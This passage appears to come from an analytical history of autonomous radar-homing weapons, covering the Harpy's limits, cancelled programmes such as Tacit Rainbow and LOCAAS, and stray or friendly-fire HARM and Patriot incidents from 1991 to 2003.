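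They cannot know which radar the weapon will attack. If the search area contains five listed radars that each transmit once an hour on average, each has one chance in five of being the first that the weapon detects. If they transmit at different rates, a radar's chance of being first is its own rate divided by the total for all five. A crew that rarely transmits is therefore less likely to be hit than a nearby crew that transmits often. The harbour radar in the table is more likely to be hit than either, because it transmits all day and its operators do not know they should hide. The weapon becomes more likely to attack a false match like this one as the military crews transmit less.

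The operators' information also goes out of date while the weapon is in the air. In the C4ISRNET interview *Five questions on autonomous weapons and the future of war*, Scharre distinguished the delay between a human decision and a machine's action from the time after which the weapon can no longer attack. A cruise missile might take 90 minutes to reach its target, and its mission ends there. The Harpy could search for about two and a half hours, and Scharre could easily imagine later weapons searching for eight hours, or for days. A truck-mounted radar travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can cover 125 kilometres in two and a half hours and 350 in seven, so it could enter the search area long after the operators had last checked who was there.

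### Five limits on the Harpy

The weapon still has much less freedom than the word "autonomous" may suggest. Five limits apply to each Harpy:

1. It attacks one target class. The seeker receives only radio signals, so it cannot home on a silent tank or on a person, although people near a radar may die in the attack. The emitter library narrows the class further, to radars with particular signals.
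2. It searches one area, which the operators set before launch. They thereby fix where it circles. Whether it would pursue a signal from just outside the boundary depends on rules that IAI has not published.
3. It makes one flight, and its fuel lasts for hours, not days.
4. It makes one attack, because the explosion destroys the weapon as well as the radar. It can break off a dive and try again, but it can hit only once.
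5. It follows fixed rules and does not learn from what it meets.

The evidence for the last limit is partly indirect because IAI has not released the software. Scharre (CNAS, 2014) judged that the technology behind the Harpy was "not particularly sophisticated" and that such a weapon had been feasible for decades. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) found references to artificial intelligence in only two of the 24 loitering munitions they had catalogued: the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2.

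Some of these limits are more secure than others. A software error cannot give the Harpy more fuel or a second warhead, or make its radio receiver detect a vehicle that is not transmitting. But the search area depends on correct programming and navigation, and the library's accuracy depends on the recordings and judgement of the people who compiled it.

Upgrades can also relax the limits without removing them. The Harpy NG still makes one flight, but that flight is 40 percent longer, and its seeker covers lower frequencies, so it can detect more of the enemy's radars. The limits apply to each weapon separately, so a commander with a full battery can still make 54 attacks.

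### Uncertainty about its use

The Harpy's design is much better documented than its use. Bode and Watts report that many people consider it an autonomous weapon, but they cite a caution from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, that it remains unclear whether armed forces have fielded systems such as the Harpy in an autonomous mode. Watts and Bode also say that, for all 24 weapons in their catalogue, they know what manufacturers advertise but not the rules under which armed forces operate them.

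The same Harpy can be autonomous in one attack and semi-autonomous in another, even though its earlier versions apparently had no radio link. If the operators have already located a particular radar, they can draw a small search area around it and set the seeker to accept only that radar's signal. The operators have then chosen the target, and the seeker only has to find it again. The Harpy NG has an option for a secondary target, which suggests that IAI expects some customers to choose a particular radar in advance.

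On its product page, IAI emphasises the other kind of use, a launch "without prior intelligence on the target's location". In its 2025 brochure, IAI also claims "unmatched mission success in combat", but gives no date, place or operator for any attack.

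## 1980 to 2010: the American and European programmes, most of them cancelled

The United States was working on a radar-hunting drone before Israel began the Harpy. In 1973 the American defence research agency, DARPA, started Axillary, a project to build small, cheap drones that would circle over an area and fly into any radar that transmitted. Singh's *Unmanned and Intelligent* quotes the US Air Force's director of reconnaissance and electronic warfare on the plan: "We don't want a man in the loop." Budget limits and a shift to more complex anti-radar systems ended Axillary.

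Over the next three decades, American, German and British engineers worked on several weapons that took over some or all of the choice of target. These seven are the best documented:

| Weapon | Country | Target class | What the seeker used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Rainbow | United States | Radars | Radio signals | Cancelled, 1990 |
| Dornier's anti-radar drone | Germany | Radars | Radio signals | Cancelled, 1994 |
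| ALARM | Britain | Radars | Radio signals | Entered service |
| Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile | United States | Ships | Radio signals and radar echoes | Entered service, withdrawn in the early 1990s |
| CBU-105 | United States | Armoured vehicles | Heat and laser measurements | Entered service |
| LOCAAS | United States | Missile launchers and tanks | Shape, measured by laser | Cancelled by 2007 |
| Dual-Mode Brimstone | Britain | Armoured vehicles | Radar images | Entered service |

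### Tacit Rainbow

The American weapon most like the Harpy was Tacit Rainbow, a jet-powered missile 2.5 metres long and weighing about 195 kilograms. The National Museum of the USAF's *Northrop AGM-136A Tacit Rainbow* explains that bombers or fighters would release it in "swarms" ahead of a raid. Each missile would fly to a programmed area and search for radars on its stored list. If a crew switched its radar off, the missile could keep circling until the radar came back on.

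The National Interest's *Tacit Rainbow* gives a claimed flight time of 80 minutes. A radar crew that transmits once an hour on average would have a 74 percent chance of transmitting at least once in that time. The real chance would have been somewhat lower, because the missile would have spent part of the flight getting to the target area.

The Air Force gave the contract to the aircraft company Northrop in 1981, with a target cost of $110.9 million and a completion date of July 1983. The missile's first air launch did not take place until July 1984. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Acquisition of the Tacit Rainbow Anti-Radiation Missile System* (1991) attributes much of the trouble to the programme's start, when secrecy kept it out of the department's normal reviews and it skipped the two early phases in which a service works out what it needs. The Air Force and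 Navy did not issue a clear statement of requirements until 1985. Northrop staff told the auditors that the Air Force had known since 1983 that the missile did not meet its specification. By 1987 the Air Force was upgrading the design because the specification itself fell short of the requirement.

In 1986 the Air Force capped its spending on development at $372.2 million. Northrop passed that figure in early 1989 and had to pay the rest itself, which it expected to be another $100 million.

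GAO's *Defense Acquisition Programs* (1989), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, records that the Air Force withdrew from a planned ground-launched version in December 1988 and the Navy from the air-launched version four months later, both to save money. By then, only one of Northrop's own test flights had been a complete success. GAO's *Electronic Warfare* (1991) reports that the missile was unreliable in tests and that the Secretary of Defense cancelled it in December 1990. The museum gives budget reasons for the cancellation. The two accounts are compatible, since an unreliable missile with rising costs is an obvious candidate for budget cuts.

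The seeker, which selected the target, seems to have been one of Tacit Rainbow's better parts. The Inspector General noted that its software had passed qualification and reliability tests, and the Air Force told GAO that the seeker had done well when a crewed aircraft carried it. The auditors complained about unclear requirements, poor quality control and badly managed contracts, but did not object to the missile choosing which radar to attack.

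The services also did not raise that objection to the two alternatives, Seek Spinner and the Harpy. Seek Spinner was an American ground-launched weapon similar to the Harpy. The Department of Defense stopped it in 1984 to concentrate on Tacit Rainbow, and Congress revived it in 1987. Congress then appropriated another $20 million for it for 1989, but a separate act prohibited any use of the money. In 1988 the Secretary of Defense ordered the services to evaluate the Harpy. Air Force and Army officials told GAO that neither weapon met their requirements, because aircraft could not launch them and they did not fit the Army's launcher.

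### Dornier's drone and the British parachute

West Germany's candidate was a propeller-driven drone from Dornier that weighed 110 kilograms and could fly for three hours. One truck carried up to 18 of them, the same number as a Harpy truck. Dornier also intended the drone to attract missiles by looking like a larger aircraft on radar, as the Israeli decoys had in 1982.

The drone's seeker was supposed to cover every radar in its target catalogue, across a wide range of frequencies. Dornier never managed to build one that worked, and the project ended in 1994, after the Soviet threat had gone. In this case the problem did lie in recognising the target, because it was hard to fit a receiver that could recognise many different radars into a small, single-use drone.

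Britain's ALARM was an anti-radiation missile launched from Royal Air Force jets. Singh describes its second mode, in which the missile climbed to 13,000 metres. If the radar shut down, the missile opened a parachute and sank slowly until the radar came back on, then attacked. At an assumed 20 metres a second, the descent would take about 11 minutes, more than twice the whole flight of a HARM but only a small fraction of the Harpy's time in the air. A radar crew who knew about the parachute would have to keep the radar off for longer, but they could be sure that the missile would come down soon.

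ALARM differed much less from existing missiles than Tacit Rainbow did. It did not need an engine that could run for an hour or more, and aircrews would normally fire it with a particular radar in mind. It was the only one of the three anti-radar weapons to enter service.

### A missile that had to search for its ship

The US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile had to search for a different reason. Ships usually stay visible on radar, but they move while the missile is in flight. *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* lists a range of 250 nautical miles and a speed of 880 kilometres an hour, or about 475 knots. At that speed, the missile needed just over half an hour to reach its maximum range.

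Suppose the crew know exactly where an enemy ship is when they fire, but not where it is heading. If the ship's top speed is v and the missile flies for a time t, the ship can be anywhere in a circle of area π(vt)². For a ship at 30 knots and a flight of half an hour, that is π × 15², or about 707 square nautical miles (2,400 square kilometres). Because the area depends on the square of the time, a 15-minute flight would make it a quarter as large, about 177 square nautical miles.

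Some distance short of the expected position, the missile began to fly in a winding pattern. It listened for the ship's radar signals and used its own active radar to lock on to a ship it had detected. If it could search a strip 10 nautical miles wide (an invented figure), it would search 4,750 square nautical miles an hour and cover the original circle in about nine minutes. But the ship would have kept moving, and by then the circle would have grown to about 1,190 square nautical miles. Searching at that rate, the missile would never cover the whole circle, because the circle's area grows faster and faster. The real odds were better, since few captains run at full speed in a random direction, and a ship using its radar can be detected from far away.

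The missile might also find the wrong ship first. On a busy sea route, a circle of 707 square nautical miles could easily contain merchant ships, and a tanker reflects radar at least as well as a destroyer.

The Navy withdrew the missile in the early 1990s, when the Soviet fleet it was meant to attack was no longer an urgent threat. This is a likelier reason than unease about autonomy, since the Navy had accepted the missile for about a decade. The Navy has since returned to the idea with a new anti-ship version, the Maritime Strike Tomahawk. Current Tomahawks have a satellite link through which a crew can change the target in flight. If somebody corrects the ship's position five minutes before the missile arrives, the circle in which the ship could be shrinks to about 20 square nautical miles. Better communications can therefore replace much of the searching that the older missile had to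 do.

### The CBU-105's long run of failures

The CBU-105, the bomb that releases 40 submunitions over a column of vehicles, grew out of the American Sensor Fuzed Weapon project. In 1989 the project seemed to be in at least as much trouble as Tacit Rainbow. GAO reported nine test failures in a row between October 1988 and April 1989, after which the Air Force threatened to terminate the contract.

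In a test in February 1989, engineers dropped 12 of the small warheads from a cable over a prepared target area, and only one hit a target. A review team concluded that the heat sensors were probably too sensitive. The sensors had reacted to debris and to the explosions of other warheads as if these were vehicles. The manufacturer, Textron, adjusted them and repeated the test in July. This time all 12 warheads fired and eight hit targets, which the Air Force counted as a success.

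Although these were failures of target recognition, the weapon was not cancelled. Work writes that the CBU-105, which had laser as well as heat sensors, was ready in 1999 and that American forces used it in Iraq in 2003. It was not much cheaper than Tacit Rainbow. GAO estimated the Sensor Fuzed Weapon at $161,000 each, while the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) puts Tacit Rainbow at $200,000. But the Air Force had wanted a weapon of this kind since the late 1970s, and a 1987 study had found that it would be considerably more effective against armoured formations than the alternatives. The Air Force was still preparing its first such study of Tacit Rainbow in 1990, nine years after development began.

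Sensor mistakes also mattered less in the CBU-105 than they would in a weapon that roams, because a person had already chosen the column to attack and the submunitions could not reach far beyond it. A sensor that mistook a burning truck for a tank would usually waste a shot on something inside the enemy formation.

### LOCAAS

The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was a miniature cruise missile designed to find vehicles over a much larger area. Work says that the United States developed it after the 1991 Gulf War to find ballistic missile launchers that hid, drove out to fire and drove away again. The research began slightly earlier, in 1990 according to Warwick, a journalist writing before the powered version existed. In 1996 an Air Force magazine article by Barela also listed tanks and surface-to-air missiles as targets. The project's best-known purpose, finding ballistic missile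 launchers, was therefore probably added because of the war.

LOCAAS could fly out as far as 70 miles and search an area of 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres), roughly 2,300 times the area a CBU-105 covers. FAS gives a smaller area of 33 square nautical miles, or about 44 square miles. The two figures may assume different distances to the target, since a shorter flight out left more fuel for the search.

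The seeker measured distances with a laser to map the shape of whatever lay below. A processor compared that shape with a library of approved targets, and the weapon attacked only if it found a match. It used the same measurements to choose where to aim and whether the warhead should form a long rod, a slug of metal or a spray of fragments, depending on how hard the target was. An operator could therefore choose a fairly narrow class of target. StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2000) gives the example of a missile programmed to look for a Soviet-designed Scud ballistic missile on its launcher and ignore the armoured vehicles guarding it.

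The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, tested almost exactly this. In the last of three flights by an unpowered version, a light aircraft released the weapon 1.8 kilometres from a group of targets, and it picked out a Scud launcher from among tanks. It carried no warhead, but Warwick reports that the company judged it would have scored a direct hit. In December 1998 the Air Force paid for a powered version, with a small jet engine that could run for 30 minutes. By late 2005 Lockheed counted five successful flights, one with a live warhead, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

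The tests showed that the weapon could recognise a launcher, but they could not show that it would almost never mistake something else for one. Suppose the 62 square miles contain one ordinary truck per square mile, and the seeker mistakes one truck in 100 for a launcher. If the weapon searches the whole area without finding a real launcher, the chance that it accepts at least one truck is 1 − 0.99^62, or about 46 percent. In an area twice as large, the chance is 71 percent. To reduce the risk to 1 percent in the original area, the seeker would have to mistake only about one truck in 6,200, and five flights are too few to establish a rate that low.

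According to Work, this kind of risk kept LOCAAS from entering service. He writes that Department of Defense leaders worried that unintended engagements were too likely, especially as the search area grew or the mission lasted longer. Boulanin and Verbruggen, who date the programme from 1990 to 2007, add technical problems and cost as reasons. They also report that the Air Force was reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

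Neither account is based on published records of the decision. Work wrote 14 years later to support the claim that the American military gives up weapons it considers too risky, and LOCAAS was his main example. He explains the leaders' concern with wording from the department's policy on autonomous weapons, which it first issued in 2012, five years after the programme ended. Boulanin and Verbruggen suggested that the debate over the cancellation needed more study. Still, both accounts give autonomy as part of the reason, and there is no comparable evidence for Tacit Rainbow.

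The engineers partly addressed the worry about control by flying a LOCAAS with a data link and an operator on 21 October 2005. The weapon covered more than 40 nautical miles in about 15 minutes, searching for targets and reporting them. Aerospace News' *Lockheed Martin Tests LOCAAS* (2005) quotes a company vice president on the "successful redirect of the weapon". Work agrees that a data link could have solved the problem, but says it would have added expense and new vulnerabilities. Safety and cost were therefore not really separate reasons, because the Air Force could have had a more controllable LOCAAS if it had been willing to pay more and depend on a radio link in wartime.

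### Brimstone

The British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile shows that an air force could accept autonomous attacks on vehicles. Its operator assigns it an area and a type of target instead of a particular vehicle. The missile uses radar to form detailed images of objects in the area and attacks only armoured vehicles. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that it can reject buses, cars and buildings. Missiles fired together can coordinate so that they do not all hit the same tank.

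No person approves the attack in this mode. As a safeguard, the operator has to judge before launch whether friendly forces or civilians are in the area and program the missile accordingly. The operator can also mark a target with a laser, which makes the weapon semi-autonomous. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of no other guided missile in service that could select its own target. They describe this capability but not how often the Royal Air Force used it.

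Brimstone and LOCAAS were designed to attack much the same kinds of target, and each compared what its sensor detected with stored information about approved targets. The main difference is that Brimstone, a rocket-powered missile, cannot circle for half an hour as LOCAAS was designed to, so the operator's judgement about who is in the area has little time to go out of date.

### Why some survived

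Only one of the three anti-radar weapons in the table entered service, compared with three of the four others. Whether a weapon entered service corresponds more closely to how long it could search than to what it was meant to hit. Tacit Rainbow, Dornier's drone and LOCAAS, none of which entered service, could all stay in the air for at least half an hour. ALARM, the CBU-105 and Brimstone all entered service, and they search for a much shorter time. The Tomahawk falls in between, since it could fly for half an hour but spent most of that time getting to the target. Boulanin and Verbruggen name three more loitering munitions designed to attack autonomously, the American NLOS-LS, the German Taifun and the British BLADE, none of which got beyond research and development.

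With so few cases, the pattern could be a coincidence, and it has no single cause. A loitering munition needs a working engine, airframe and seeker, all cheap enough to throw away. IAI's Harpy met these requirements, but Tacit Rainbow and Dornier's drone fell short before anyone had to decide whether to trust them in combat.

Whether a weapon attacked radars or vehicles affected the objections to it more than the outcome of its programme. In the 1970s an Air Force director did not want a person in the loop of a drone that attacked radars, and in 1989 Air Force officials rejected the Harpy because aircraft could not launch it. The Air Force was later reluctant to release an anti-vehicle weapon that it could not control throughout the flight. This suggests that officers accepted autonomy more easily in weapons that attacked radars, but attitudes may also have changed over three decades, and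 a data link was a more practical alternative by 2005 than in 1973.

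## 1991 to 2003: radar-homing weapons in war and their errors

IAI has published no record of what its Harpys have hit, but the American HARM has a long combat history. In *Suppression of Enemy Air Defences*, Royal Air Force Squadron Leader Andrew counted some 3,000 combat firings of the HARM by the end of the Kosovo war in 1999. Like the Harpy, the HARM recognises a radar only by its signal, and in the wars from 1991 to 2003 it sometimes attacked or landed on things nobody meant to hit.

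### Iraq, 1991

On the first night of the Gulf War, in January 1991, the American-led coalition sent in decoy drones, as Israel had in the Bekaa Valley. When Iraqi crews switched on their radars, American aircraft fired HARMs at them. According to Andrew, aircraft fired over 200 missiles in one wave against Baghdad's defences.

In *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge*, an article drawn from a RAND study, Lambeth (2002) reports that the coalition detected nearly 100 Iraqi radar emissions in the first four hours and fired more than 500 HARMs in the first 24. By the sixth day, Iraqi radar emissions had fallen by 95 percent. The coalition then turned from suppressing the sites to destroying them with bombs and other missiles.

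Andrew gives a total of about 2,000 HARMs for the whole war. A private data page, *Air-Delivered Munitions in Desert Storm*, gives 1,961, at $257,000 each. Nobody seems to know how many of them destroyed a radar. Andrew writes that analysts had great difficulty assessing the shots after the war because there was so little tangible evidence. From the air, a destroyed radar looks the same as one that a frightened crew has switched off, since neither transmits.

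The effect on Iraqi air defence is clearer. General Horner, who commanded the air campaign, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Electronic Storm* that surface-to-air missiles shot down "something like ten planes", although Iraq fired thousands. The US Air Force alone flew 65,000 sorties. Horner credited jamming as well as the aircraft that hunted radars, so the HARM was only part of the reason for the low losses.

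### Kosovo, 1999

Serbian crews had seen what happened to Iraq, and by the time NATO began bombing in March 1999, they had moved many of their missile batteries out of their bases. They kept their radars off most of the time. An American officer told reporters that a crew would transmit for 20 seconds and then shut down, before a HARM fired from more than about 12 kilometres away could arrive.

NATO fired at least 743 HARMs in 78 days, according to Lambeth, and Andrew puts the figure above 800. In the last week of the war, NATO could confirm the destruction of only three of Serbia's 25 or so mobile SA-6 batteries. These figures don't show how many HARMs it took to destroy a battery, because NATO also aimed HARMs at other radars, fired many only to keep radars off the air, and attacked the batteries with bombs. But the HARM did not destroy the Serbian air defences. According to a US Air Force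 Materiel Command history, the Serbs fired as many missiles on the last day as on the first.

The campaign went much better as suppression. The Serbs fired more than 800 surface-to-air missiles and shot down two aircraft. Lambeth estimates that at most about a third of the launches were guided. NATO pilots still had to stay above 15,000 feet for most of the war, mainly because of guns and shoulder-fired missiles, which a HARM could not find.

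Staying silent had drawbacks for the Serbs, but Lambeth suggests they could do it because NATO was having little success against Serbian troops in the field. If NATO had been killing those troops in large numbers, the army would have demanded a more active air defence, and the radar crews would have had to transmit. A crew's willingness to stay silent therefore depends partly on what it is supposed to protect.

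NATO also had to assign aircraft to suppression until the end, which left fewer for other targets. Those aircraft usually could not react in time. By the time an F-16 crew had detected a missile launch and fired a HARM, the Serbian missile had already hit or missed its target. So crews often fired pre-emptively at suspected sites. Lambeth reports that well over half of the HARM shots were pre-emptive, which makes more than 370 missiles.

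### What a HARM does without a signal

According to Andrew, a pre-emptive shot usually found nothing to home on. The HARM then flattened its flight path and kept searching for other suitable signals. If it found none, it glided into the ground, possibly far beyond the crew's aim point. It did the same if it lost the signal of a radar that had been transmitting at launch. If more than half of the pre-emptive missiles fired in 1999 received no signal, at least 185 came down without finding a radar.

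The British ALARM, by contrast, could still detect radar signals as it fell, but it did not change course towards a substitute target. Without a signal, it dropped on the position the crew had programmed. For this reason, Andrew thought it should have been the first choice for pre-emptive shots. Andrew's squadron flew the ALARM and had an interest in saying so, but the argument does not depend on that. A missile that falls where someone aimed it can still hit the wrong thing, but only within a small area that people have had a chance to check.

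The HARM is also hard to classify as either semi-autonomous or autonomous. A crew may fire it at one particular radar, but if that radar goes silent and the missile turns towards another, no person has chosen the new target. The missile is then autonomous for the last minute or so of its flight, though nobody intended to use it that way.

### American radars and an American bomber, 1991

In the Gulf War, at least four HARMs "evidently" left their Iraqi targets in flight and picked up American radars, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* (1991), which lists the incidents in the Pentagon's final tally. Two struck ground sites, killing one Marine and wounding three others. Two more exploded near American warships without causing casualties.

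The naval cases are harder to verify than the strikes on the ground sites. Naval Intelligence Professionals' *H059.1 Desert Storm Part 2 (February 1991)* (2021) describes an explosion on 3 February that lightly damaged the USS *Nicholas* with shrapnel, and gives a stray HARM as a more likely cause than a mine. This incident may be one of the two cases in the tally.

In each of these shots, people had decided to attack an Iraqi radar, but the seeker accepted an American one. The magazine says that the missiles "flexed" target frequencies, which suggests that the American radars were using frequencies the seekers were set to accept. The target class was wide enough to include friendly radars, and there was no search area to keep the missile away from them.

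Another HARM apparently hit an American B-52 bomber, though The War Zone, a defence news site, says accounts differ. In its version, two B-52s were flying low over Iraq at night, with F-4Gs above to protect them from air defences. An F-4G crew detected what seemed to be the radar of an anti-aircraft gun in the bombers' path and fired. The missile exploded just behind one of the bombers and tore off the end of its tail. The bomber's crew landed it in Saudi Arabia.

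The most likely explanation is that the emitter library grouped many gun radars with similar signals under one general heading, which also covered the radar that aimed the B-52's tail guns. (Some people blame the bomber's missile warning radar, or think the F-4G crew mistook the bomber's signal for an Iraqi one before firing.) On the usual account, the crew selected a gun radar without knowing its exact type, and the seeker chose the bomber because the target class was too broad. The harbour radar in the invented library illustrates the same kind of error, but in this real case the false match was one of the aircraft the crew had come to protect.

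### A house in Sofia, 1999

On the evening of 28 April 1999 a HARM wrecked a house in a suburb of Sofia, the capital of Bulgaria, which was not a party to the war. Nobody was hurt. CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia* reports NATO's explanation that a Yugoslav radar had locked on to a NATO jet, the pilot fired in self-defence, and the missile strayed after the radar switched off.

The distances are compatible with this account. CBS News puts the suburb 40 miles (64 kilometres) from the Yugoslav border. Scharre and Horowitz give the HARM a range of 90 kilometres, so one fired from up to 26 kilometres inside Yugoslavia could have reached the suburb. In the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb*, some analysts speculated that the Yugoslavs had deliberately provoked the shot near the border. That is possible, but a crew that only wanted to survive would also have switched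 off its radar.

Here the pilot correctly chose a hostile radar that was transmitting. The seeker lost the signal, and there is no evidence that it found another one in Sofia. The missile probably flew on until it came down. Its programming had no geographic limit to keep it inside Yugoslavia. Andrew mentions that later models could include some kind of flight limit.

Other missiles also crossed that border. A British minister told Parliament in June 1999 that six missiles had fallen on Bulgaria since the war began, and that NATO had admitted to five of them (Hansard, *HL Deb 07 June 1999 vol 601 c141WA*, 1999). The minister did not say how many were HARMs.

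### The Patriot crew that saw an anti-radiation missile, 2003

The threat of anti-radiation missiles also led to an error by radar operators. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery.

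According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and a few other features, including the lack of a reply to an electronic "friend or foe" signal. Its criteria were "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles in service around the world. As the Tornado began its descent towards its base, its flight path met these criteria. The British inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have.

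The friend-or-foe check should have caught the mistake, but it failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the two kinds of check that coalition aircraft used. Its main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew also had limited information about other aircraft in the area.

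A person made the final decision. The inquiry says the battery was operating "autonomously", but it means apart from its headquarters. The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given little attention to false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But if the aircraft had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting would probably have killed the crew or at least destroyed their radar.

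DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the failure of the Tornado's equipment and found that the missile crew had followed their rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among eight contributory factors. The British account is more convincing, because one broken transponder should not be enough to make a friendly aircraft a target.

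### The F-16 that hit a Patriot radar

Allied pilots became nervous about the Patriots. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes Lambeth on aircrews who had to manoeuvre hard and make "frantic calls" to make a Patriot radar break its lock. On 24 March, the day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a HARM, which damaged the radar.

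Central Command confirmed this much in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Nobody was hurt, apparently because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery, according to an unnamed official in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003). The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* adds that the battery was preparing to fire and that the pilot averted disaster by firing first.

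The seeker worked correctly and attacked the radar that the pilot had chosen. If the pilot mistook it for an Iraqi radar, the error was in the identification before launch. If the pilot recognised a Patriot and fired in self-defence, the attack was deliberate and the error was the battery's. The missile could not correct either error, because a Patriot radar sends out the same signal whether its crew has locked on to a friend or an enemy.

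### Four kinds of failure

In the 1991 strikes on American radars, the weapons hit the kind of target they were designed to attack, but it belonged to their own side. The 2003 strike on a Patriot radar was the same kind of error if the pilot did not recognise the radar as friendly. Aircraft usually carry friend-or-foe equipment to prevent such errors, but it relies on sending a signal and waiting for a reply. A seeker that only receives cannot send that signal, and the Tornado case shows that a friendly aircraft can fail to reply for innocent reasons.

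A weapon can home on **the right signal in the wrong place**, as happened over Sofia. This error is the easiest of the four to prevent, because a weapon can determine its own position much more reliably than it can identify a radar's owner. The ALARM's vertical drop was one solution.

A **decoy transmitter** imitates a radar's signal to draw the weapon away from the real one. There seems to be no well-documented case of a HARM hitting a decoy in these wars, but that is weak evidence that none did, because an attacker who sees a decoy go off the air after an explosion may well record a successful hit on a radar.

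A real radar must transmit enough power for a faint echo to come back, whereas a decoy's signal only has to reach the seeker, so the decoy can be much weaker and cheaper. It also needs to copy only the features that the seeker checks against its library. Suppose one radar and three decoys transmit equally often and the seeker cannot tell them apart. Each weapon then has a one in four chance of choosing the radar. If the defenders replace each decoy they lose, the attacker needs an average of four weapons for every radar hit, which would cost about a million dollars at the HARM's 1991 price. A strike on a decoy need not harm anyone unless the decoy stands near people's homes.

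There is also no well-documented case from these wars of a radar-homing weapon hitting a civilian radar, or one with both civilian and military uses. An airport radar may guide airliners and also report aircraft to an air defence command post by telephone line. Its signal is the same whether or not it sends these reports, so a weapon's seeker cannot detect the military use.

Even a purely military radar can be off limits for reasons that its signal does not reveal. In 1999 NATO would not give its air commanders political clearance to attack the most troublesome early warning radars in Montenegro, although those radars were warning the Serbs of raids. People choosing targets could follow that restriction, but they could have kept a weapon that searched for its own targets from attacking those radars only by excluding Montenegro from its search area.

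### Why these errors do not give a rate for the Harpy

Crews launched most of these missiles at a radar they had chosen, or at a place where they expected one. The errors therefore show how signal matching can fail, but not how often a loitering weapon would attack the wrong target.

The Pentagon counted four errors among about 2,000 HARMs, or one in 500. If the risk depended only on time in the air, a seven-hour Harpy flight, which lasts as long as 93 HARM flights, would carry a risk of about 17 percent. There is little reason to believe that number. Most HARMs had a target from the start and spent little or no time searching for another, which suggests that the risk per minute of searching is higher. On the other hand, a Harpy that loses its signal goes back to circling instead of flying on, and its operators can put the search area well away from their own radars. The count of four is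 also incomplete. It leaves out the B-52 and covers only attacks on the coalition's own side, so a HARM that hit an Iraqi weather radar would not have appeared in it.

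## Why radars came before other targets

Despite the HARM's mistakes, armed forces trusted radar-homing weapons more than weapons that hunt vehicles. Writers who explain this often do not separate why autonomy was useful against radars from why it was acceptable. Usefulness alone cannot explain the difference. American strategy documents, as Boulanin and Verbruggen summarise them, list many jobs in which autonomy would help, from mine-hunting and cyber-defence to strikes inside heavily defended areas, but armed forces have let weapons choose their own targets in only a few of them.

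### What autonomy added

An air force often does not know where the radars are. Brown points out that modern missile crews can fire and drive off within minutes, so a missile aimed at a launcher's last position may hit an empty field. Sdrakas (2026), in *An MDO Approach to NATO's Counter-IADS Strategy*, reports that in the war of June 2025 Iran moved its batteries and restored coverage within 24 to 48 hours of the first Israeli attacks, which left few openings for the HARM. Israel responded with constant surveillance and repeated drone attacks. To hit targets that hide and move, an attacker therefore needs something that can search for a long time, but it does not also have to choose the target, as in 1982, when drones searched and people still chose the batteries.

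Radar crews also transmit only briefly, so a machine's faster reaction is an advantage, but a limited one. Suppose a weapon takes 40 seconds to dive, and asking a person for approval adds 10. With or without approval, a crew that transmits for 20 seconds switches off before impact, and the weapon hits a crew that transmits for two minutes. Approval changes the result only if the crew switches off between 40 and 50 seconds after the weapon detects the signal.

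A bigger drawback of approval is that it requires many people. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an estimate that keeping one surveillance drone on station took a rotating crew of 30, plus 80 people to handle the data. A radar-homing weapon would need far fewer because it needs no video, but an army that launched 54 Harpys would still want dozens of operators on hand for hours, ready to answer within seconds.

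The danger to aircrews is probably the most familiar reason. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* says the United States lost more than 200 aircraft to surface-to-air missiles in Vietnam, and that the designers of loitering munitions reduced the risk by taking the pilot out of the aircraft. The risk has grown since Vietnam. Brown gives the Russian S-400 a range of 247 miles and a recent American anti-radiation missile just over 60. An aircraft would be exposed to the S-400 for about 187 miles before it could fire, unless it flew low enough to hide behind the horizon.

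Even with no pilot on board, a remotely controlled drone still needed a person to choose its targets. In December 1971, the company Teledyne Ryan delivered one that could fire a Maverick missile. The US Air Force hoped that such drones would weaken North Vietnamese air defences before crewed aircraft arrived. Brown explains that the operators could not find the camouflaged missile sites through the drone's television camera. The Air Force did not use the drone for this because it did no better than F-4 crews, who could not find the sites either. Barrie, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy*, add that a later version had an ungainly launch and recovery system, and that the 1979 arms treaty with the Soviet Union would have counted it as a cruise missile. The remote operator's main problem was finding the target, which a radio seeker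 can do without a picture as long as the radar is transmitting.

The best argument for letting a weapon choose its own target is that radio links are unreliable, and an operator who has lost contact cannot choose one. Brown worried that China and Russia could attack the satellites that American crews use to control their drones. Matthew Corbett, in a collection from the Modern War Institute at West Point (2025), describes how jamming in Ukraine has made the link a weak point for small drones too. Brookings notes that a rule requiring human approval would make loitering munitions less useful where links fail.

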